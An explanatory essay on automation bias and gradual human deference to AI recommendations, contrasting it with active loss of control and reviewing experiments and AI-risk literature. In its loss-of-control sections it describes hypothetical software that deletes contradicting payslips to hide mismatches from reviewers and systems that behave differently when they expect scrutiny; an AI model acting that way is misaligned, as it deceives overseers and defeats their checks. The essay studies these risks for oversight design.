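# Gradual Deference to AI Recommendations under Time Pressure and Institutional Authority

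## What it means to defer to an AI recommendation

Deferring to an AI recommendation means accepting it because of its source, without judging the case oneself. The question arises wherever software recommends and a person formally decides, as in benefits offices, hospitals, courts and military headquarters. Such software is called a decision support system, whether it runs on hand-written rules or machine learning. By the 1990s, psychologists were studying how people use it in aircraft cockpits. Medical researchers also took up the subject, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

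Suppose a clerk in a benefits office has an hour to sign forty recommended decisions, or ninety seconds per file. Each file shows a suggested outcome (pay, refuse, ask for more documents) and a button that confirms it. To check a recommendation properly, the clerk has to open the payslips and compare them with the income the claimant declared. If that takes five minutes, the clerk can check at most twelve files and must either confirm the other twenty-eight on the recommendation alone or leave them until tomorrow.

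The clerk formally makes every decision, because the clerk's name is on each one that goes out. The effective decision belongs to whoever's judgement determines the outcome, and in the unchecked files that is no longer the clerk. The number of checked files can fall from twelve to five and then to none without any dramatic event. Some reports call this gradual loss of decision-making "passive loss of control", to distinguish it from the active kind, in which an AI system works against human control.

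### Deference, reliance and error

Reliance is broader than deference and covers any use of a system's output. A clerk who uses software to add up payslips but decides the claim herself relies on the software without deferring to it about the outcome. Some researchers use "reliance" more narrowly, for what people do while a system signals that all is well, and use "compliance" for what they do when it signals that action is needed. Goddard (2012) mentions this distinction in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis built around a systematic review.

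Deference can be reasonable if the software gets more files right than a clerk could in ninety seconds per file, at least until the clerk has more time. Automation bias is a mistaken form of deference, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) applied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

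Those errors come in two forms. A commission error means acting on wrong automated advice. For example, the software counts a one-off payment as monthly income and recommends refusal, and the clerk refuses. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a duplicate claim goes through because no warning appeared on the screen.

Complacency is related to automation bias. It occurs when a person with several tasks at once stops watching the one a machine is handling. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both in experts as well as beginners, and reported that simple practice does not eliminate complacency.

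These failings depend partly on conditions the user does not set, such as the clerk's ninety seconds. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore looks at the organisation and the technical design as well as the user.

### The flight-simulator experiments

The pilots in the 1998 study flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that when the crew alerting system falsely announced an engine fire, almost all of the pilots shut down an engine. The experimenters had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other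 signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

So the pilots knew the rule and did not apply it. The event cannot show how much the automation added, since a crew with no alerting system cannot be given a false alert. Aviation Today mentions a separate study by other researchers that offers some comparison. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment. According to Goddard, a 1997 study by Mosier's group found a 55% rate of omission errors and no commission errors. If that study covers the same flights, the absence of commission errors is hard to reconcile with the engine shutdowns.

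Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a cleaner experiment in 1999, with students in place of pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the full design. Eighty undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

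Each student faced 100 events. The aided group received a correct prompt for 88 of them, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. The figure for unaided students on the wrong-prompt events was calculated by subtraction from Skitka's totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
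| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce. Students without it missed 3% of the same events. On the six wrong prompts, the aided group did what the aid directed 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (Skitka's discussion also gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events, but the averages imply 59%.)

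People usually cite the experiment for those error rates, but the bottom row of the table deserves as much attention. Students with the aid got about 11 more events right where it was correct and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong, for a net gain of about five. As a group they scored 88.7, which was better than students working alone but barely better than the 88 they would have scored by always obeying the aid they were supposed to check. The gauges and the map gave them all the information they needed to score 100.

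By the same numbers, the aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 when it was not. If students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping overall once faults reached roughly one event in five. But they might well have behaved differently. Goddard's review includes evidence that people watch an unreliable system more closely and sometimes perform better as a result.

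High trust in the aid does not explain the result. The students estimated its reliability at about 81 or 82%, when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct directions. Their feeling that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task was a better predictor, and it correlated at 0.66 with the number of wrong prompts they followed. As far as Skitka could measure, the aid did not free up effort for other things. Students with it found the work just as difficult and tracked the target no better than students without it.

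In a follow-up with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, participants followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong prompts. Neither having a partner nor seeing the word "Verify" on the screen made a detectable difference. This result is discouraging for offices that require a second signature to catch hurried clerks' mistakes.

Still, the participants were students earning course credit, and nobody's life or livelihood was at stake. Checking was also unusually easy, because an infallible gauge on the same screen showed the correct answer. Our clerk has only payslips, which take five minutes to read and may be incomplete.

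### Error rates in medicine, and newer systems

A clinician's position is closer to the clerk's, because checking a diagnosis takes work. Goddard's review looked for negative consultations, in which a clinician has the right answer, consults the system and switches to a wrong one. Four studies published between 1999 and 2006 reported this in 6%, 7%, 8% (21 of 272) and 11% of cases.

Most of these systems did more good than harm. In the study with the 6% figure, clinicians corrected a wrong answer after consulting the software in 12% of cases. In the study with the 7% figure, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. The 11% figure is less clearly about advice, because it comes from a study in which clinicians chose electronic reference sources for themselves rather than using a system that recommends a decision.

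Goddard also pooled four experiments that compared clinicians who received wrong advice with clinicians who received none. Three involved reading electrocardiograms, and in the fourth nurses looked for errors in drug administration. Participants erred in 231 of 427 cases with wrong advice and in 172 of 407 cases with no advice. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice increased the risk of error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Later papers sometimes credit this figure to a different review, Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017). *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) does so when reporting a 7% rate of negative consultations among pathology experts.

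Human-factors researchers had mostly held that automation bias appears only when people juggle several tasks, as pilots do. Lyell and Coiera screened 890 papers, kept 40, six of them from health care, and found the bias in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, and the machine's answer was hard to check. A clerk who does one thing at a time at a quiet desk is therefore not safe from the bias. Lyell and Coiera noted that few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

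All this work concerns older aids, mostly ones that did one narrow thing. On recommendations labeled "AI", *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, relies chiefly on an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

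These drops are much larger than any in Goddard's pool, partly because of two features of the study's design. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study compares right suggestions with wrong ones and has no readings without a suggestion. The suggestions also didn't come from an AI product, although the radiologists believed they did. The result measures how strongly radiologists follow suggestions they believe come from an AI, which matters a good deal for deference, but it doesn't give an error rate for a working hospital system.

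The same review found no study that directly tested whether current generative models, which write their answers in fluent prose, make matters worse. It considers this plausible, because confident language can suggest more certainty than the output deserves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. It also describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may do well on some hard tasks and fail on easier ones. This makes it harder to decide when to defer, because people ordinarily infer from a colleague's success with difficult cases that the colleague can handle simple ones, and that inference can fail with a jagged system.

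### Three ways to measure influence

The override rate is the number of decisions that depart from the recommendation, divided by the number of recommendations. If a clerk changes two outcomes out of forty, the rate is 5%. It can be calculated from ordinary records, but it is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether the clerk examined the files. If the software is wrong in exactly two of the forty, a clerk who studies every file and corrects those two has the same override rate as one who signs thirty-eight unread and changes two at random to look diligent.

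A more informative measure is the share of correct first judgements that wrong advice overturns. It requires the person to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation. Suppose the clerk does this for 100 files and gets 70 right. The software then gives a wrong recommendation on ten of those 70, and the clerk switches to it in six. Wrong advice has therefore overturned six of the 70 correct judgements, or 8.6%.

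Researchers divide by different totals, however. Goddard's 6 to 11% are shares of all cases, which for this clerk would mean 6 out of 100. Dividing instead by the ten files in which the clerk's own judgement was correct and the advice was wrong gives 60%. An office can use the low figures to estimate how much damage to expect overall, given how often the software errs. The 60% measures how often the clerk gives up a correct judgement when the software is wrong.

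For numerical judgements, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which records how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the recommendation:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

If the clerk first estimates a claimant's monthly income at 1,200 euros, the software suggests 1,600 and the clerk settles on 1,500, the weight is 300/400, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved about 0.3 of the way toward the advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk with AI assistance moved about 0.54 of the way.

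The ideal weight on advice is above 0. When two estimates are independent, unbiased and equally accurate, the best guess is their average, so the right weight is 0.5. More generally, if the person's errors have variance *p* and the adviser's have variance *a*, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is *p*/(*p* + *a*). An adviser whose typical error is half the person's has a quarter of the variance and should get a weight of 0.8. By that standard, the clerk's 0.75 might be slightly too low.

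The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Its value is negative when a person moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 when they overshoot it. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can hide the true size of the effect.

### Why agreement alone does not prove deference

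A clerk's signature under a recommendation can come about in quite different ways. The clerk may have read the file and reached the same conclusion. The clerk may also have made the same mistake as the software independently, perhaps because a badly completed form caused both errors, or may have signed without looking at the file.

A clerk will often agree with the software without deferring to it. Suppose that on a yes-or-no decision the clerk, working alone, is right 90% of the time and the software 95% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. Both will be right in 85.5% of files and both wrong in 0.5%, so they will agree in 86%. In practice the same files tend to be hard for both, which raises the figure. An agreement rate of 90% is therefore weak evidence of deference, and even 99% could occur without it if the clerk is careful and the system is very good.

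Agreement with wrong advice also needs a baseline, even though it looks like stronger evidence of deference. In the experiments Goddard pooled, 54% of cases with wrong advice ended in error, compared with 42% of cases with no advice. The advice therefore accounts for roughly 12 of those 54 points, and attributing all the errors to deference would overstate its effect more than fourfold.

Good evidence has to come from cases where judging and deferring lead to different answers. The simulator experiments created such cases by making the prompt contradict the gauges. An office can create them by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong, or it can have some clerks decide without seeing the software's answer. It can also ask clerks for their own judgement before showing them the recommendation, though this may change the behaviour under study, because people may hold more firmly to an answer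 they have already written down. If none of these is possible, the office can check what the clerk looked at. A log showing that twenty-eight sets of payslips were still unopened at the end of the hour is better evidence of deference than the forty signatures.

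## How gradual deference differs from overt loss of control

A log of unopened payslips shows that a clerk has stopped making decisions, but it isn't evidence that the software has misbehaved. A neighbouring office might use software that can also edit case files, and that deletes any payslip contradicting its recommendation so that reviewers won't find the mismatch. The two offices could refuse exactly the same claimants, but only the second office's software is undermining the people who supervise it. The clerks in the first office gradually came to defer to the software without any such interference.

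Writers on AI risk use "loss of control" for both situations, although the causes differ and so do the remedies.

### Passive and active loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) divides loss of control into passive and active kinds, which correspond to gradual deference and overt loss of control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and oversight lapses. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or people may trust the system strongly and have no duty to check it. In active loss of control, which most researchers discuss, a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do this, or the behaviour may be unintended. The report bases its concern about the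 passive kind partly on research into automation bias and partly on competition, which can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

A clerk who defers to AI recommendations does not quite fit the description of passive loss of control. The report defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or stop it, and the clerk still has that ability. It also uses the phrase "loss of control scenario" only for cases with no clear path to regaining control, whereas an office can usually regain control of its decisions by giving clerks more time. Everyday deference is therefore better seen as an early or small-scale form of passive loss of control than as a full example.

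Active loss of control has since become less hypothetical. According to the same report, experts agreed in January 2025 that existing systems could not undermine human control. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) described control-undermining behaviour as a major practical challenge to safety testing.

"Gradual" and "overt" are not exact opposites, since the first describes speed and the second describes what the AI does. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a contrast based more on speed. Its decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, while its accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes collapse. These disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks and surveillance,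 none of which requires anyone to defer to a machine. The literature review in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists speed separately from whether the loss of control is active or passive. Deference could develop quickly, for example if an office halved the time per file on Monday and staff had stopped checking by Friday. Software could also undermine its supervisors slowly, for example by deleting payslips one at a time.

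*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument about gradual loss of control. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states have always needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over that work, the need weakens, and institutions can drift away from what people want without any AI planning it. Politicians might still formally make the decisions while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Most of the argument concerns AI replacing people, and deference is only one part of it. A clerk who defers to AI keeps the job, so employment figures would not reveal the deference.

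*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar "erosion of control", in which dependence on AI could reinforce itself. Firms that insist on human judgement fall behind, and the firms that remain work at a pace only more AI can sustain. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off eventually becomes too expensive. The paper calls this structural loss of control, and distinguishes it from an individual deliberately releasing a harmful system and from automated AI research accidentally outpacing its safeguards. Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, it argues from incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone.

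Other recent work deliberately leaves the gradual kind out. In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) plotted twelve scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic damage as a proxy for both. They derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
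- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A footnote excludes human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. The degrees of loss of control describe how bad an event is, whatever caused it. A nationwide run of wrong refusals might count as bounded loss of control whether clerks had stopped checking or software had deleted the evidence, but deference that had not yet done damage would not count.

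Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also set passive cases aside in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies for signs of eight properties that could help a system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that there is supporting evidence but it has significant weaknesses. They stress that this is not an estimate of probability, and the studies cover systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a developer's inability to predict or steer what a system does. By that definition, a benefits office could stop judging claims altogether without any loss of control, as long as the software did what its developer expected.

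*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Control also exists at different levels and belongs to particular people. A clerk may lose control of individual claims while a minister keeps control of the benefits budget. This account fits the clerk's case best, although it is broad enough to cover many problems unrelated to AI.

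### A point-by-point comparison

| Question | Gradual deference | Overt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI need aims of its own? | No; a fixed set of rules is enough | It must act against its supervisors, on its own account or on someone's instructions |
| Who could notice? | Clerks, auditors and claimants, though each sees only part of the pattern | Whoever monitors the system, unless it hides what it does |
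| Does any single step break a rule? | Often not | Usually |
| Where does responsibility lie? | Spread among clerks, managers, buyers and suppliers | Easier to trace to whoever built, instructed or gave access to the system |
| How reversible is it? | Easily at first, less so as skills and staff disappear | From fully reversible to not at all |
| Which remedy fits? | Time, staff, independent checks and different targets | Better training of the AI, limited permissions, monitoring and a working off switch |

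Students in Skitka's 1999 experiment followed most of the aid's wrong prompts, even though the aid had no aims. By contrast, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, active loss of control requires a system to have capabilities that could undermine control and to use them. "Aims" here is loose shorthand for whatever leads a system to use those capabilities, and does not imply consciousness.

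Researchers disagree about whether society as a whole would notice gradual deference. Kulveit and colleagues expect the usual means of correction to fail, because companies and states that profit from AI will use their growing influence to shape policy and public opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance and organised conflict. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they think is coming and may mobilise well before they lose their influence. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but Jedlička's evidence is social theory and historical analogy, so it cannot establish whether resistance would be strong enough or come in time.

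Resistance also depends on someone knowing that a mistake has happened. If the office wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant has good reason to complain, but if it overpays, the claimant may say nothing until the office demands the money back. An office that judged its clerks' deference by complaints would then notice more of the wrongful refusals than the overpayments.

Rule-breaking is easier to locate when the loss of control is overt. An investigator can establish when the software deleted a payslip and whether it had permission. In the deferring office, one manager sets a target of forty files an hour, another leaves a vacancy unfilled, and a supplier makes "confirm" the largest button on the screen. All three may be acting within their authority. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional,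 involving many agents and having no single defining event. The clerk may be breaking a rule by not considering each file, but punishing the clerk would leave the forty-file target in place.

Neither kind is clearly easier to reverse. Uuk and colleagues focus on power-seeking systems because, they argue, a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that behaves unpredictably. That seems right, but they are not comparing power-seeking with dependence. An office that has relied on software for fifteen years may have no one left who can decide a claim without it, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare a society in that position to one trying to shut down its power grid. The damage from the payslip-deleting software may be quite easy to repair if the office keeps backups.

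Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be a sufficient remedy. They propose measuring human influence (for example, tracking the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems), requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and strengthening democratic processes. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value organisations lose to a limit, the more they will want to get around it. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting what a system can reach and what it may do there, and weighing the benefits of reduced human oversight against the risks. Although they exclude disempowerment, this weighing is also useful to an office worried about deference, because it requires someone to decide how much checking to give up.

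### Why testing a model does not reveal deference

Developers look for misbehaviour by giving a model tasks and examining what it does. Deference is the behaviour of users, and it can change while the model stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Testing the model alone could not measure either influence.

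Suppose the benefits software is wrong in 5% of files, and the clerk catches every error in the files they check. If the clerk checks twelve of the forty files each hour, an average of 1.4 errors get through (5% of the remaining 28). If the clerk checks none, an average of two get through. The software scores 95% on an accuracy test either way. The supplier then releases a version that is wrong in only 2% of files, and the clerk stops checking altogether. The clerk no longer decides anything, but the work is faster and an average of 0.8 errors an hour get through, fewer than when the clerk was checking the older version.

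Barrett and colleagues use a method better suited to this problem, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which comes from safety-critical industries. Analysts start by listing the outcomes they want to prevent, rather than by asking which component broke. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, and work out how each control action could become unsafe. Barrett and colleagues emphasize that each AI might operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard. In the benefits office, an analyst might draw the clerk as a controller who needs evidence about each claim and time to act on it. The ninety-second limit would then appear as a fault in the diagram, even though the software works as designed.

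Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about whole societies, which could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its local instructions. More realistic tests of models would not solve this unless the tests also included users.

Tests of the model alone can still find features that may encourage deference, such as flattery or unjustified confidence. The office has to test the clerks and the software together to find out whether the clerks defer.

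### Does willing delegation give up control?

Organisations delegate all the time, often harmlessly. A manager who lets software add up the wages still controls the payroll. If a system is reliable and people choose to rely on it, they have arguably given up nothing of value and gained time for other things.

The framework of Chin and colleagues supports much of this objection, because it allows people to keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. But it also sets four conditions:

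1. People must be able to set their goals and change them later.
2. They need a working loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
3. They need enough capacity to deal with disturbances, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety.
4. The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

If the law changed so that one-off payments no longer counted as income, and nobody updated the software, an office where some clerks still read payslips would probably find out within days. An office that relied on the software for all its information about errors might not find out until the first successful appeals. It would then need people who could decide claims by hand while the supplier fixed the fault. It could fail the second and third conditions even if its software had been almost perfect until the law changed.

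Delegation can therefore preserve control if the organisation keeps an independent check on results and enough skilled people to take the work back. Gradual deference tends to weaken both, and it is often less voluntary than the objection assumes. The clerk with twenty-eight unread files never chose to delegate them, even if confirming them was sensible in the time available. The managers may believe that clerks still read everything.

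Gradual deference also erodes officials' discretion, a loss that accuracy figures would miss. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use discretion in applying the law and can question or refuse orders, which ties even harsh governments to some extent to the people they govern. If a government quietly instructed the benefits office to refuse claims from its critics, clerks who read files might notice and object. Clerks who only confirm recommendations would probably process the refusals, and the software could cause this harm while carrying out its instructions with perfect accuracy. Discretion also leaves room for prejudice and favouritism, and Kulveit and colleagues list less low-level corruption among the possible benefits of AI in government.

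Uuk and colleagues describe the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that handing all decisions to AI amounts to loss of control, because the system would then pursue goals autonomously and no longer follow human commands or intentions. That may be true of a system with authority over everything, but it is too strong for delegation that someone chose and can still check and reverse, as when an office samples its files and can cancel the contract. Reliable software and a lack of complaints don't by themselves show that an office has kept control.

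### Do the two kinds merge?

The opposite objection is that the distinction is too sharp. If clerks never open payslips, software that deletes them could go unnoticed for years. People who have stopped checking cannot tell an honest system from one that works against them, so gradual deference may be the first stage of overt loss of control.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that a system acts against its developers' and users' intentions, or an ordinary malfunction. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. A clerk who approves recommendations without reading them might also approve a request for access to the case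 files without reading it.

AI companies also face a version of this problem. According to the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. If staff accept the overseeing system's conclusions without evaluating them, they are deferring where they most need to catch a system that resists control.

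Gradual deference can make overt loss of control more likely and harder to detect, but they are different problems, because each can happen without the other. The students in Skitka's experiment deferred to an aid that could not have plotted against anyone. Attentive clerks who open every file can still reach the wrong answer if the software has already removed the relevant payslip. The remedies also differ, since more time would not help those clerks much, and perfectly honest software would not get the other office's twenty-eight files read.

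An office that suspects its software could try to find out which problem it has by checking two random samples of files against payslips obtained directly from employers. It would tell the system in advance that people will check one sample, and check the other without warning. Similar error rates in both would point to ordinary mistakes that clerks had stopped catching. A much higher rate in the unannounced sample would suggest that the system behaves differently when it expects scrutiny. Similar rates would not completely rule out that behaviour in a capable system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A system that recognised the announcement as a test might behave well on both samples until the checking stopped.

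## Why deference grows through cost of delay, blame and learned trust

A clerk who stops opening payslips need not be lazy or gullible. Checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing, so a sensible person does it only when it seems worth the trouble. A simple rule illustrates the choice. Check a recommendation when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the person's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and *d* is the chance that a check would find the error. *L* is the loss the person would bear for an undetected error, and *c* is the cost of checking, including delay. People don't make this calculation explicitly, but it shows how their behaviour can change even if they stay the same.

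Suppose the clerk believes that the software is wrong in 5% of files and that a check would catch 60% of the errors. An uncaught error would cause the clerk 100 units of trouble, and a check causes 2. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Situation | p | d | L | c | Value of a check | Does the clerk check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.6 | 100 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
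| A backlog doubles the cost of checking | 0.05 | 0.6 | 100 | 4 | 3 | No |
| The office excuses errors made in agreement with the software | 0.05 | 0.6 | 40 | 2 | 1.2 | No |
| Ten files pass with no error noticed | 0.033 | 0.6 | 100 | 2 | 2 | No |

The last row assumes that the clerk learns from experience, so that *p* equals 1/(20 + *n*) after *n* files in which no error came to light. It starts at 1/20 and falls to 1/30 after ten files, when checking and not checking are equally good for the clerk. Backlogs clear and managers change their minds, but this effect does not wear off by itself, because a clerk who has stopped checking does not notice the errors that would raise *p* again.

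*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a fuller model with the same structure, in which a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how thoroughly to check the result. The model also subtracts the labour of redoing the task from the benefit of finding an error. This is realistic, since a clerk who finds a mistake must then work out the file by hand.

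In their model, a tiny difference in ability can tip a worker from careful checking to none at all. Deference can still grow gradually across an office, because clerks differ in skill, workload and fear of blame, and some kinds of file are harder to check than others. If each clerk abruptly stops checking each kind of file at a different time, the total amount of checking in the office will decline slowly.

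### How trust lowers the expected chance of error

The formula 1/(20 + *n*) is a standard statistical estimate for someone who starts as if they had seen one error in twenty files and then adds each new file to the tally. But a file the clerk has checked and counted as correct may still contain an error, because the clerk misses four errors in ten. If the software were wrong in 20% of files, four times the clerk's starting estimate, ten checks would still find no errors 28% of the time. An unread file provides no evidence, so a careful clerk would leave *p* at 1/30 after the checking stops. A less careful one would count every file with no known error as a success and let *p* keep falling.

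Ten clean files are far too few to show that checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, considers a worker for whom checking is worthwhile until the AI's error rate falls below about 0.85%. The worker would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. By the same method, our clerk would need 149 clean checks. That is a demanding standard for a decision about one file, but a clerk who stops checking is in effect deciding about every later file too.

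Lijo also tested the effect of a mistaken *p*, using an AI model as the reviewer. The model had to check nine figures in each brief against company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were one-tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through. Because the reviewer was software with explicit costs in its instructions, the experiment shows that the logic works but provides little evidence about how people behave.

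For people, the standard account is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, so a clerk may distrust the software and still confirm its recommendations because the queue is long.

People learn to trust automation mainly by relying on it and seeing how it performs, and they may watch it less once they trust it. As a result, Lee and See write, "trust may continue to grow even if occasional faults occur." Similarly, in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, a person who looks away from the automation looks away more readily next time if nothing bad happens, but pays closer attention again after noticing a failure.

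Small differences in initial trust can have large effects. Lee and See suggest that a slightly more trusting operator may switch the automation on, see it work and trust it more, while a slightly warier one stays with manual control and never learns that it works. Hearsay also affects trust. In an experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. A new clerk who hears from colleagues that the software is hardly ever wrong might start with *p* at 1/40. A check would then be worth only 1.5, so the clerk would never open a payslip.

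A visible failure can restart checking, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI systems that write code for them, participants more often caught a hidden defect when it came straight after an obvious failure, but the advantage shrank if a correct interaction came in between. In our example, suppose the clerk confirms the eleventh file without reading it and a complaint then reveals that it was wrong. The tally now gives *p* as 2/31, so checking is worthwhile again, but only for another 29 files if the clerk notices no further errors.

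It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a decline in checking is reasonable. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that as reviewers of AI-written code approved more of it over time, they left 28% fewer comments. The paper considers justified trust, workload and habit as explanations, and favours habit. It argues that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the code would have approved more of it while inspecting it just as closely. Under the checking rule, however, justified trust reduces inspection, because a lower *p* makes each check worth less. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The paper accepts that some of the reduction may be rational, but its evidence separates habit from rational behaviour less clearly than its argument suggests.

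Even errors that everyone notices may fail to raise *p*. Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. On earlier flights, engineers had seen erosion of the rubber seals that later failed on Challenger, and foam debris of the kind that later struck Columbia. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had solved the problem. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added heat-resistant putty as extra sealant, and the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Eventually the damage occurred so regularly that it looked like part of normal operation. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

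The parallel with NASA is that a run of acceptable outcomes changes what people regard as a warning, though NASA's engineers did examine the damage and were not deferring to a machine. In the benefits office, a manager might know that the software sometimes counts an annual bonus as monthly pay and file this under "known issues" because few claimants have complained.

### Why checks may find less

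*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why *d* can be low from the outset. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a system "an impossible task".

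The benefits clerk can read the payslips, but someone supervising an AI agent through a many-step task may have nothing so easy to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. The agent's step-by-step record was cumbersome to read, and participants using it missed small errors with large effects. Long records of this kind raise *c* without raising *d* very much.

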